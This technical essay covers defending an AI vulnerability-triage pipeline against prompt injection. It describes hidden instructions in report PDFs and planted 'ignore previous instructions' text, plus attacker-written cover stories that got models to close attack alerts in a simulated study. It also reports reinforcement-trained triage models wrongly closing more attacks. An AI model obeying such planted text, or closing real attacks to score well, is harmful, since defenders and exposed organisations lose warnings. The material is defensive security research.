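The dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Willison, suits the VPN report well. If an analyst wants to send a summary to the gateway's vendor, the planning model writes four steps: store the PDF as REPORT; have the reading model summarise it and store the result as SUMMARY; look up the vendor's address in the team's directory; and mail SUMMARY to that address. The planning model receives only the names REPORT and SUMMARY, and ordinary software inserts the contents when it sends the mail. The hidden sentences on page 11 can distort the summary, but they cannot add a recipient, because the model that chooses recipients never receives them.

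Triage also involves decisions that depend on the report's contents, such as which queue it should enter. The reading model can pass on the relevant details through a form with fixed fields. In the closest published case, a résumé screener, a separate model converts each résumé into fields such as years of experience, and software then ranks the candidates. A dishonest candidate can inflate their own entry but cannot make the system mark down someone else's. Similarly, using a separate reading model for each report would stop an attacker's second report from directly changing the score of the first.

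The form should contain as little free text as possible. A CVSS 3.1 base vector has 2,592 possible values, or a little over 11 bits, and an SSVC outcome with four options has two bits. Neither has room for a written instruction. For a programming agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting function names to 30 characters. A similar limit on product names would be weaker, because "ignore flaws in this product" is only 28 characters long. The team should match the product against a list instead.

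Even a short form can leak secrets if the reading model has access to any. A hijacked model could use one severity score to signal "yes" and another to signal "no", and a sender who saw the scores of many reports could piece together an answer. The reading model should therefore have no access to other embargoed cases. The form has no room for the steps that reproduce the flaw, but the pipeline can pass them to the test machine and the analyst as stored text that the planning model never sees.

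### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy, and lets the labels determine where it may go and what it may trigger. The checks form a deterministic policy, which is ordinary code that applies fixed rules and cannot be talked out of them. *SPA* (2026) traces the rules to two classic security models, Bell–LaPadula for secrecy and Biba for trust. The algorithm is short:

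1. Label each item when it enters the pipeline, according to who could have written it and who may read it.
2. Give each output the lowest trust and the highest secrecy of all its inputs.
3. Before an action, check that the decision to take it is trusted enough.
4. Check that every recipient may read the content.
5. Run the action only if it passes both checks. Otherwise, stop or ask a person.

If an output depends on inputs *x* and *y*, the labels combine like this:

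trust(output) = the lower of trust(*x*) and trust(*y*)

readers(output) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The symbol ∩ means only people who may read both inputs may read the output. This rule is deliberately cautious. Software can't reliably determine which parts of a model's context influenced its answer, so the rule treats all of them as if they did.

Here are possible labels for the VPN case, assuming that the analyst's request contains nothing secret:

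| Item | Inputs | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's request | None | Trusted | Anyone |
| VPN report | None | Untrusted | Team, researcher, vendor |
| Register of organisations with the gateway | None | Trusted | Team |
| Summary of the report | Request and report | Untrusted | Team, researcher, vendor |
| Notes on exposed hospitals | Summary and register | Untrusted | Team |

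The software applies the checks to each proposed action:

| Proposed action | Is the decision trusted? | May the recipient read it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the summary to the vendor's address in the team's directory, as the analyst asked | Yes | Yes | Run |
| Mail the summary to an address from page 12 of the PDF | No, because the address is untrusted | Unknown | Stop |
| Mail the notes on exposed hospitals to the vendor | Yes | No | Stop |
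| Extend the deadline because a model that read the PDF proposes it | No | Yes, because the change stays within the team | Ask an analyst |

The summary can go to the vendor only because the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message, provided that the decision to send it and the recipient are trusted. If the planning model had read the PDF itself, its whole context would have become untrusted, and the software would have blocked this message too.

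Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* why a system needs both a secrecy check and a trust check. The secrecy check alone limits what an attacker can learn but does not prevent a hijacking. The trust check alone allows any disclosure that results from a trusted decision, on the assumption that the disclosure was intended. Even with both checks, an outsider may learn something from the order or timing of the system's actions. For example, a sudden message to the vendor suggests that the team takes the report seriously.

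### What CaMeL and FIDES achieve, and what they cost

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds these labels to an agent. When a tool returns data that would make the planning model's context less trusted, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the model only the name. A separate model without tools can answer questions about the stored data. FIDES also labels answers by how much information they can carry, so a policy might accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but reject an untrusted paragraph.

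CaMeL takes the "code, then execute" approach. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a planning model writes a Python program from the user's request before it sees any outside data. A reading model without tools processes the untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the security policy whenever the program calls a tool.

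Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. Costa and colleagues got these results with GPT-4o. They removed cases in which the benchmark had wrongly counted an attack as successful, and measured the completed tasks without any attack:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
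|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without policy checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the checks, which is still a large loss compared with the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

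The zeros depend on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real team doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use, and it might trust its own log records, including usernames. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a similar gap in CaMeL, which trusts the user's initial prompt. If an analyst pastes a paragraph from the PDF into a request, the software may treat the pasted text as the analyst's own words.

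Accounts of CaMeL's usefulness differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits it with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a competing system. The adapter used to fit CaMeL to the test may have put it at a disadvantage. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports a collapse in usefulness when CaMeL's policy checks are on, so the test setup probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

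Turning the checks off is a poor way to recover the lost performance. In the same reruns without policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. Two other attacks took control of which actions the agent chose. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a loop that could carry out whatever instruction the file contained. A triage team could make the same mistake by asking an agent to follow the steps in a vulnerability report.

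Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on ordinary tasks happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes the data showed that the task needed a step the program didn't have. In other cases, a search returned data for something close to what the user had asked about, and the program carried on. In the VPN case, a program might request records on version 9.1 of the gateway, receive those for 9.0, and use them without detecting the mismatch.

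Separation also takes more computing time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, among agents that operate a computer through its screen, one based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. One based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step. Wang and colleagues found that defences that control agents' actions can cost up to three times as much as the undefended system or refuse complex tasks early. Writing a one-page summary of a vulnerability report takes far fewer steps than operating a computer, so the overhead for triage would probably be nearer the lower figures.

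### Passing work from one agent to another

Protecting each agent separately doesn't necessarily protect a chain of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three CaMeL agents send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email a copy to an outside address. The first two agents correctly treated it as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and sent the email.

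The VPN pipeline could fail the same way if its analysis agent sent its mail agent a single message containing the instruction "Tell the vendor the following" and a summary of the PDF. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. The mail agent's planning model would receive only an instruction to send the stored summary to the vendor, and the summary would keep its labels.

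Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. These tests used no extra rules about which data could go to which tool. Without protection, the rate varied widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 may be due to the benchmark's weaker attacks, because stronger ones have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

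On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. With multi-CaMeL, the rate fell a further 3.2 points on average and less than one point for those two models. The loss may therefore shrink as models improve. However, the guarantee is incomplete because the interpreter can miss indirect influences, such as a value that depends on an untrusted condition, and the design covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy.

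Other successors from 2026 try to make labels less restrictive, because a single untrusted sentence in a model's context makes the whole answer untrusted. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an answer and keeps only their labels. None of 34 attack calls got past a policy based on its estimates, but an estimate can miss an influential input and drop a label that a fixed rule would keep. *APPA* (2026) keeps the cautious labels and, when a check stops an action, searches for a permitted way to continue. *APPA* seems the better choice for embargoed reports, where wrongly removing one label could lead to an exploit being published.

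*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes GAAP, which keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. Such a history might help with the earlier problem of harmless facts that identify a vulnerable hospital when combined, because the software could at least take into account what it had already disclosed to the same person.

### Elastic's two machines

Elastic uses a coarser form of separation in production. A new report from HackerOne enters a search index and triggers a workflow, which creates a small virtual machine to analyze the report without running the submitter's code. If the analysis recommends reproduction, the workflow creates a larger machine to run the code. Both machines start from the fixed image that holds the triage rules, and both shut down after at most 30 minutes. They keep nothing for the next report, so a hostile submission cannot store instructions that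 would affect later analyses.

On the first machine, Claude works through eight stages:

1. Summarise the claim.
2. Decide whether it describes a real security problem or normal product behaviour.
3. Identify a realistic attacker and what the attacker would gain.
4. Check that the company still maintains the affected version.
5. Calculate a CVSS score.
6. Decide whether an automatic test is possible.
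7. Recommend reproduction, acceptance as a theoretical flaw, rejection or a request for more information.
8. Look for bias and compare the recommendation with past cases.

The separate review can then agree, adjust the details or disagree. If it disagrees, the workflow stops and an engineer gets both versions. The analysis stage rejects about 70% of reports.

For the rest, the second machine can install the relevant Elastic products and run the submitter's steps in a container, an isolated environment inside the machine. The container is limited to 512 MB of memory, one processor core and five minutes of running time. It can read the test files but not change them, and it normally has no internet access. If a product needs to download other software, only that product's container gets a connection, through a proxy that handles all outgoing web traffic. Elastic does not list the sites the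 proxy permits, which matters because even a permitted site can receive stolen data.

The results go to cloud storage. The workflow software then posts them on HackerOne as an internal comment, which the submitter cannot see. A person must approve every external action. Elastic calls this requirement its most important protection, and the design supports that view, because a hijacked analysis could mislead the engineer but should not be able to write to the submitter.

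Whether the model lacks that power depends on which credentials it can access, and Elastic's article is inconsistent about this. It says one reason for using two machines is that the analysis environment has access to the HackerOne credentials, but its list of defences places the HackerOne token in the workflow software, out of the agent's reach. If the first description is right, a hijacked model might be able to contact HackerOne directly and bypass the human approval.

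The protection inside the machines also has a weak point. The agent doesn't run as an administrator, but it belongs to the group that manages Docker containers, which usually lets an account gain administrator rights on the machine. An administrator can read credentials held in memory. Deleting the machine after 30 minutes limits how long an intruder can stay, but it doesn't prevent them from copying a key, which takes seconds.

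In Elastic's own comparison with past decisions, its system agreed with human analysts on 85% of 764 reports. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reports the analysts had accepted. If they had rejected 80%, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 80% of the time. Elastic also tuned its rules on its full collection of more than 3,300 reports and doesn't say whether it kept the 764 separate. If it didn't, the system may do worse on new reports.

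Five rounds of tuning on a sample of 300 reports raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and precision, presumably the share of accepted reports that analysts had also accepted, from 52% to 68%. The company doesn't publish the share of valid reports that the system rejected, which matters more when someone is trying to hide a flaw. A run on the full collection showed that the system rejected reports of cross-site scripting too often.

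In over 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system adopted the submitter's language without checking it. The separate review caught errors in roughly 15% of validation cases, such as inflated scores, anchoring on the submitter's severity rating, or failure to recognise normal product behaviour. Elastic has not published a test in which someone tried to inject instructions, so these figures measure ordinary triage performance rather than security.

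A report typically costs about $2, which covers analysis ($0.50 to $1.15) and any reproduction ($0.80 to $4.90). At that price, the hypothetical team could afford two machines per report. But the team would have to be careful with the next feature Elastic plans, which feeds analysts' decisions back into the system, because it would expose the system to the slow stream of misleading submissions described earlier.

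### Rights for each part of the VPN pipeline

The hypothetical team can combine Elastic's separate machines with a planning model that never reads submissions:

| Component | May read | May write | Credentials | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extractor | One PDF | Extracted text and page images for that case | None | None |
| Reading model | The extracted text and approved scoring rules | A summary for the analyst and a form with fixed fields | None | None, with the model on a local server |
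| Form checker (ordinary code) | The form | Draft values in one case record | A token for that record | Ticket system only |
| Planning model | The analyst's request, and the names and labels of stored items | A proposed list of actions | None | None, with the model on a local server |
| Test machine | The exploit and reproduction steps | Test results and changes to a test gateway | None that work elsewhere | Isolated test network |
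| Action service (ordinary code) | Approved actions, labels and the stored items they need | Mail and tickets | Limited mail and ticket tokens | Mail and ticket servers only |
| Analyst | The original PDF and the full case | Corrections and approvals | A personal login | Normal office access |

The action service has the most dangerous credentials, so no language model runs inside it. It accepts only a few kinds of action, checks the labels itself, and takes recipients from the team's directory. An attacker who controls the reading model can put a false value in the form or a misleading sentence in the summary, but cannot search the mailbox or send anything.

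If the team used an outside model service, the two models would each need a network connection and an API key. A small program between the model's machine and the service could hold the key and pass on only requests to that service. Using an outside service would also create the copies described earlier on the provider's systems, so it would not suit a report marked TLP:RED.

The team would have to maintain seven components instead of one agent, and each connection between them is another place where a mistake could occur. A smaller team could start by removing the mail and repository credentials from any model that reads submissions. That change doesn't require a new research system, and it prevents the worst outcomes in the earlier example.

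### False values in permitted fields

Suppose every component works as intended, but the false claim about administrators leads the reading model to enter "high" for the privileges an attack requires. The form checker accepts the answer because "high" is one of the three permitted values. The labels correctly mark it as untrusted, nothing leaks, and no unauthorised action runs, but the draft score is still 7.2 instead of 9.8.

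Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their résumé screener, where an injection can still make the reading model report that a candidate has many years of experience. They suggest that the system show where each value came from. This would help the team's analyst find the sentence about administrators on page 4, but it would not show whether the sentence is true.

Costa and colleagues describe a stricter policy that requires trusted content as well as a trusted decision. This policy would stop a manipulated summary from leaving the system automatically. If the team applied it to scoring, however, the report could not influence its own score, and the team would have no use for the model.

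Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A fixed program might alert the duty officer if the score is at least 9 and otherwise put the case in the ordinary queue. The researcher cannot add a third option, but can use a false statement to determine which of the two the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their security guarantee does not rule it out. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems failed on mostly the same few cases, including one where the user had asked the system to make a payment by following a document's instructions. It suggests that these cases show a limit of information-flow defences in general.

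Even a decision based only on trusted data can be wrong. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment amount and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. This broke no rule, because the amount came from a trusted field. The team's model could make a similar mistake by relying on a trusted but outdated network diagram.

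## Deciding what the model may decide, and what people must review

The draft score of 7.2 does little harm if an analyst checks it against the PDF and corrects it. But if software closes the case or puts it in a slow queue because of that score, hospitals may keep running a gateway that anyone on the internet can take over. The hypothetical team therefore has to decide which actions can be taken on the model's answer alone.

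### Advising, ranking and closing

A model that only advises adds a summary and a proposed score to a case that a person will read anyway. If it also ranks cases, it determines which ones people read first, and if it can close cases, it determines which ones people never read.

Letting the model close cases is more dangerous than letting it summarize or rank them, because wrong closures usually go unnoticed. An analyst may notice a wrong summary, and a case ranked too low is still in the queue next week. A wrongly closed case creates no further work, so it looks like a success in the team's statistics. An honest researcher may complain if a report is rejected, but a log alert has no sender to object.

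When the queue is too long for people to finish, ranking cases has the same effect as closing some of them. If sixty cases arrive each week and the duty officers can read forty, the twenty ranked lowest go unread. Reports can also be filtered out before they reach the team's own pipeline. At Elastic, for example, people make the final decision only on reports that HackerOne's AI has passed on.

### What a model closed in a simulated company

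The most detailed measurements of wrongful closure come from Canale's preprint of November 2026. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, with 200 employees, 35 log sources and about 415,000 logged events a day. The logs contained 26 types of attack, such as stolen sessions and insiders misusing emergency access. They also contained harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as nightly backups.

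Ordinary software first combined weak signals about the same person, device or service into alerts with a risk score. The LLM then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the person's role and working hours. Its prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. If the LLM output "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alert.

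In one simulated two-day period, the software detected 39 of 73 attacks before the model saw anything. These are the results after different models had triaged the alerts:

| Triage | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Flash-lite with a gate on closures | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
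| Gemini 4 with tools to look up more events | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

Without a gate or tools, both models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31 to 44% of the attacks. The gate allowed a model to close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This kept six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had removed.

An attack counts as lost only if every alert about it is closed. Flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack, but some of those attacks had other alerts. A team that measures only how many alerts the model closes correctly would not know how many attacks were lost.

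None of the models' answers cited an event that was missing from the alert. A second run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, so asking the same model again would not have exposed the mistakes.

### Attackers who retry

Canale also planted fixed commands such as "ignore previous instructions" in fields an attacker can write to, and compared each attack with and without them. Flash-lite closed one attack because of the added text, and Gemini 4 closed none.

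An attacker who could retry did much better. In this test, another model wrote text for fields the attacker controls, such as a program's name or the stated reason for emergency access. It saw the verdict and tried again if the case stayed open. The texts that worked were cover stories. One program name described a debugging session "authorized by" the reliability engineers for an urgent fix, and one justification cited a maintenance ticket.

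Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any manipulation. The attacker got 22% of the other 27 closed at the first attempt, 37% within four attempts and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 without manipulation. The attacker got 17% of the other 24 closed at the first attempt, and three more attempts added none. Canale did not give the attacker eight attempts against Gemini 4, so the fair comparison is at four attempts, 37% against 17%. With the gate, flash-lite's rate within eight attempts fell from 56% to 30%, and Gemini 4's rate within four fell from 17% to 8%.

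These percentages leave out the attacks that the models closed without help. With those included, flash-lite had closed about 34 of 46 attacks by the end, and Gemini 4 had closed about 8 of 28.

The attacker needed to learn the verdict after each attempt. Someone who plants text in a login record usually doesn't learn it, but a bug bounty hunter would, because the program tells submitters whether it accepted their reports. The model called the case malicious in more than 80% of the attempts, so retrying also leaves a trail, and a series of similar submissions with changing explanations is a reason to involve an analyst.

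### A policy that runs before the model

Canale's recommended pipeline applies a deterministic policy before any alert reaches the model. The policy sends rare, severe signals, such as a program escaping from its container, straight to analysts, along with every alert that has a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model receives only the remaining alerts and may close one only if it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9.

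Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 decided whether analysts saw the other 25 and passed on all of them, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Canale then fixed the design and generated three new periods, in which Gemini 4 failed to pass on four of 128 detected attacks.

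This good result depended more on having several alerts per attack than on the model's judgment. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but at least one other alert for each attack stayed open, because the detection software spreads evidence across all the accounts and machines an attack touches. A vulnerability report usually has no such backup. The VPN flaw may reach the team in a single PDF, and if the model closes that case, nothing else about the flaw remains in the queue.

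The test of the full pipeline against an attacker who could retry was small, because only eight of the 25 attacks included text that the attacker could write. The attacker tried to hide seven of them and failed each time, but seven straight failures would still happen about 6% of the time if the true success rate were one in three. When Canale rescored the eighth attack, Gemini 4 closed it without any manipulation by the attacker, although it had kept that attack open in the original run.

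The results also call for caution because the study is a preprint by one author, and its simulated company logs everything and knows who owns every device, which real companies rarely manage. The pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of the types left out of tuning. Attacks of the left-out types mostly failed to trigger an alert, so a better model at the end of the pipeline would not have helped. On a real set of login records, Canale's pipelines found the known intruders only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day. Canale has published the code and result files, so others can check the figures.

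The invented team can copy the idea but not the risk score, since no detector has watched the VPN flaw before the PDF arrives. Its policy would have to use facts that the sender cannot write. These rules are one possibility, and the first that matches would apply:

| What ordinary software can establish | What the model may do |
|---|---|
| The extracted text differs from the visible page | Advise only |
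| The flaw is on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities | Advise only |
| The product is in the team's register and faces the internet | Advise only |
| The report is an exact copy of one in a case that is still open | Close it and link it to that case |
| A scanner alert concerns software that the inventory shows nobody has installed | Close it |
| Anything else, including an unknown product | Rank it, with a date by which a person must read it |

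A sender who names the wrong product can move the report down the queue but cannot get it closed. Because the policy is strict, the model would close few reports from researchers and save less time than the team might hope. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend human review of log alerts before a model's answer suppresses an escalation.

### Training a local model to close fewer attacks

A team that cannot send its data to an outside service may want to train its own triage model. Canale did this with Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. Canale first used supervised training on alerts with known answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours those that score best.

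The scoring rule gave 1 point for closing a false alarm and took away 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to a person earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm to a person earned nothing. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, the average scores are:

Closing: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

Sending to review: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × 0.5 = 0.5*p*

Closing an alert scores better whenever *p*, the probability that it is an attack, is below 0.4. A model that learned this rule perfectly would close an alert with a 35% chance of being an attack, which few security teams would accept.

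To see how the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of it and then tested the models on alerts about those types:

| Training | Unfamiliar attack alerts wrongly closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|
| One supervised pass | 36% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement (six runs) | 43–86% | 94–99% |
| Two supervised passes | 13% | 89% |

Every reinforcement run made the model wrongly close more attacks. The scoring rule is a plausible cause, but Canale treats it as a hypothesis. Increasing the penalty for closing an attack fivefold lowered wrongful closures in one run and slightly raised them in another. However, when the training covered all the attack types, a single reinforcement run lowered wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, compared with 45% for flash-lite on the same alerts. A team that tested only on familiar attacks could therefore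 conclude that reinforcement had made its model safer.

In the full pipeline, the model with one supervised pass missed 15 of the 25 attacks left to it, and the reinforced model missed four. The model with two supervised passes missed none but let through 10.2 false alarms a day, against 5.8 for Gemini 4. All three gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example did, so the gate's confidence test never stopped them. Canale suggests calculating confidence outside the model's text, for instance from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, but did not test this.

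The local models answered in under a second, while Gemini 4 took about seven seconds. At this volume, reserving a suitable graphics processor for two days cost about $190, compared with about $2 for two days of calls to Gemini 4. For reports marked TLP:RED, the team might accept the higher price to keep the text on its own machines.

### Estimating how many serious reports disappear

The team can estimate its expected losses with a short formula:

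Serious reports lost = *N* × *s* × *w* × *u*

*N* is the number of serious reports in a period, *s* the share of them that the model may close, *w* the chance that it wrongly closes one of those, and *u* the share of closures that nobody rechecks. Suppose the team receives 140 serious reports in half a year and rechecks a tenth of all closures:

| Model's authority | Calculation | Serious reports lost |
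|---|---|---|
| May close a fifth of serious reports | 140 × 0.2 × 0.17 × 0.9 | about 4.3 |
| May close any report | 140 × 1 × 0.17 × 0.9 | about 21 |

These inputs are illustrative. The 0.2 is close to Canale's 25 of 127 attacks, and the 0.17 matches the retrying attacker's success rate against Gemini 4, but both come from simulated alerts. Nobody seems to have published such figures for vulnerability reports.

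Under the formula, rechecking a fifth of closures instead of a tenth lowers the first result only from 4.3 to 3.8, while halving the share of serious reports that the model may close lowers it to 2.1. That share can differ greatly from the share of all reports it may close, so a good policy might let the model close half of the incoming reports but very few of the serious ones.

The estimate is probably too low if someone is trying to hide a flaw. Attackers who know the policy will write reports that the model is allowed to decide on, which raises *s*, and will retry, which raises *w*. The formula also assumes that a recheck always finds the mistake.

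### Reports that nobody reads

The comparison so far makes the manual process look better than it is, because it assumes that people would read everything the model doesn't close, and security teams often can't. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that analysts facing too many alerts often investigate only a limited number of them. If the invented team reads reports in order of arrival and never gets to 15% of them, it leaves about 21 of the 140 serious reports unread, as many as it would lose by letting the model close anything. Even if it left only 3% unread, it would miss about four serious reports.

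This problem gets worse as an organization grows. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one well-tuned pipeline found while raising at most ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%. The computers handled the load easily, but there was ten times as much harmless activity for each attack. A team whose workload grows this way without new staff will miss cases however carefully it reads, and a model may be better than chance at choosing which ones to skip.

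Speed is another argument for automation. In a simulated response to the 73 attacks, people who reviewed every alert contained 32, with a median time of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. Letting the model isolate machines and close alerts by itself cut the median time to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day. But this approach contained only 17 attacks, and two of its 16 daily actions were taken against harmless activity. Automatic action makes most sense where a mistake is easy to undo, such as briefly isolating one laptop.

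The best evidence for automation from tests with real analysts is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts sorted suspicious emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The agent closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts see only the rest. Bono calculates that analysts would then find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without the agent. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the gain was still about threefold. Roughly 80% of the gain came from removing the harmless emails, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

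### What analysts do with a wrong verdict

The same trial gives a measure of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. As Liu and Gao explain in their review of earlier research, it causes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something the machine did not flag. To test this, Bono replaced some of the agent's correct verdicts with wrong ones and gave them plausible explanations:

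| Agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent | Analysts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "not malicious" | Missed 46% of these malicious emails | Missed 17% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Flagged 54% of these harmless emails | Flagged 48% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Analysts evidently checked accusations but were much more willing to accept reassurance. As with severity scores, false reassurance is the more dangerous error.

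Some of the gap may have another cause. Analysts with the agent saw the emails labeled malicious first, so the wrongly cleared ones came late in the queue. The other group saw the emails in random order. Bono had also told the first group that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, so it was fairly reasonable to trust them.

Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it anyway. But analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent would have cleared, so the team could instead have people review cleared cases without showing them the verdict. This takes more time and produces more false alarms: the unaided analysts flagged about a third of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, compared with 14% for those who saw its verdict. Bono's arrangement may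 be better for thousands of suspicious emails, but reviewing without the verdict seems worth the extra work for a few dozen reports a month about internet-facing gateways.

Other evidence on experts is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with strong effects used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer. Bono's participants were professionals doing a realistic task and still showed a large effect, but they were paid partly for speed and were not protecting their own employer. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have tested how trust signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

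Over-reliance was a central concern among the 25 people from security operations centres interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Fatigue probably makes it worse. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people skip independent checks more often when their mental workload is high. A duty officer who approves sixty harmless proposals in a shift may give the sixty-first very little thought, so requiring approval for everything can make reviews less careful where they matter.

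### Showing the evidence before the summary

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model were easier to read and could reduce the analysts' effort.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what a reviewer should see. Online workers checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate while seeing different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the AI was least certain. When workers saw only search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had got wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the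 AI was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong.

In a later round, after the workers had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped them significantly, and showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered their accuracy. Experienced analysts may be more like these practised workers than like the beginners. If so, showing them many quotations would help little, and a prominent verdict could do harm. But fact-checking sentences is very different from judging a VPN exploit, and nobody was trying to deceive the workers.

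Reviewers can also stay independent by deciding before they see the model's answer, which Liu and Gao report reduces over-reliance. Asking reviewers smaller questions may help too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People who answered parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance.

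For the VPN report, the duty officer's screen could first show page 4 as the researcher laid it out, with the sentence about administrators marked as the sender's claim. The officer would then answer a narrow question, such as whether anything besides that sentence shows that an attacker must log in. The screen would show the model's rating of "high" for required privileges and its score of 7.2 only after the officer had answered. If the officer and the model disagreed, software would keep the case open until a second analyst had looked at it.

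This takes longer than clicking "approve", so the team should probably reserve it for proposals to close a case or extend a deadline. If the model selects the passages shown on the screen, it can leave out the page that contradicts its answer, so the officer also needs access to the whole PDF. The officer may believe the false sentence on page 4 as readily as the model did, unless the screen shows that nobody has yet tried the exploit without logging in.

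## Testing a pipeline and recovering from a suspected manipulation

A duty officer may approve a wrong score without anyone noticing, so the team in this invented example cannot tell from its ordinary statistics how easily a sender can manipulate the pipeline. The team can find out by running altered reports through the pipeline and counting the wrong decisions.

### The same report with and without added text

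The team starts with an old report whose correct outcome it knows. It removes that case from the archive, since the pipeline might otherwise retrieve the answer. It then runs the report through the pipeline twice, once unchanged and once with an added sentence, much as Canale did with simulated attacks.

A single pair of runs proves little because a model can give different answers to the same input. Microsoft warns that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. The team therefore has to measure how often the outcome changes when nobody has added anything. It should also try a harmless paragraph of similar length, because any extra text can tip a borderline answer. These results are invented:

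| Version of the VPN report | Runs | Outcome "coordinate" | Outcome "track" |
|---|---|---|---|
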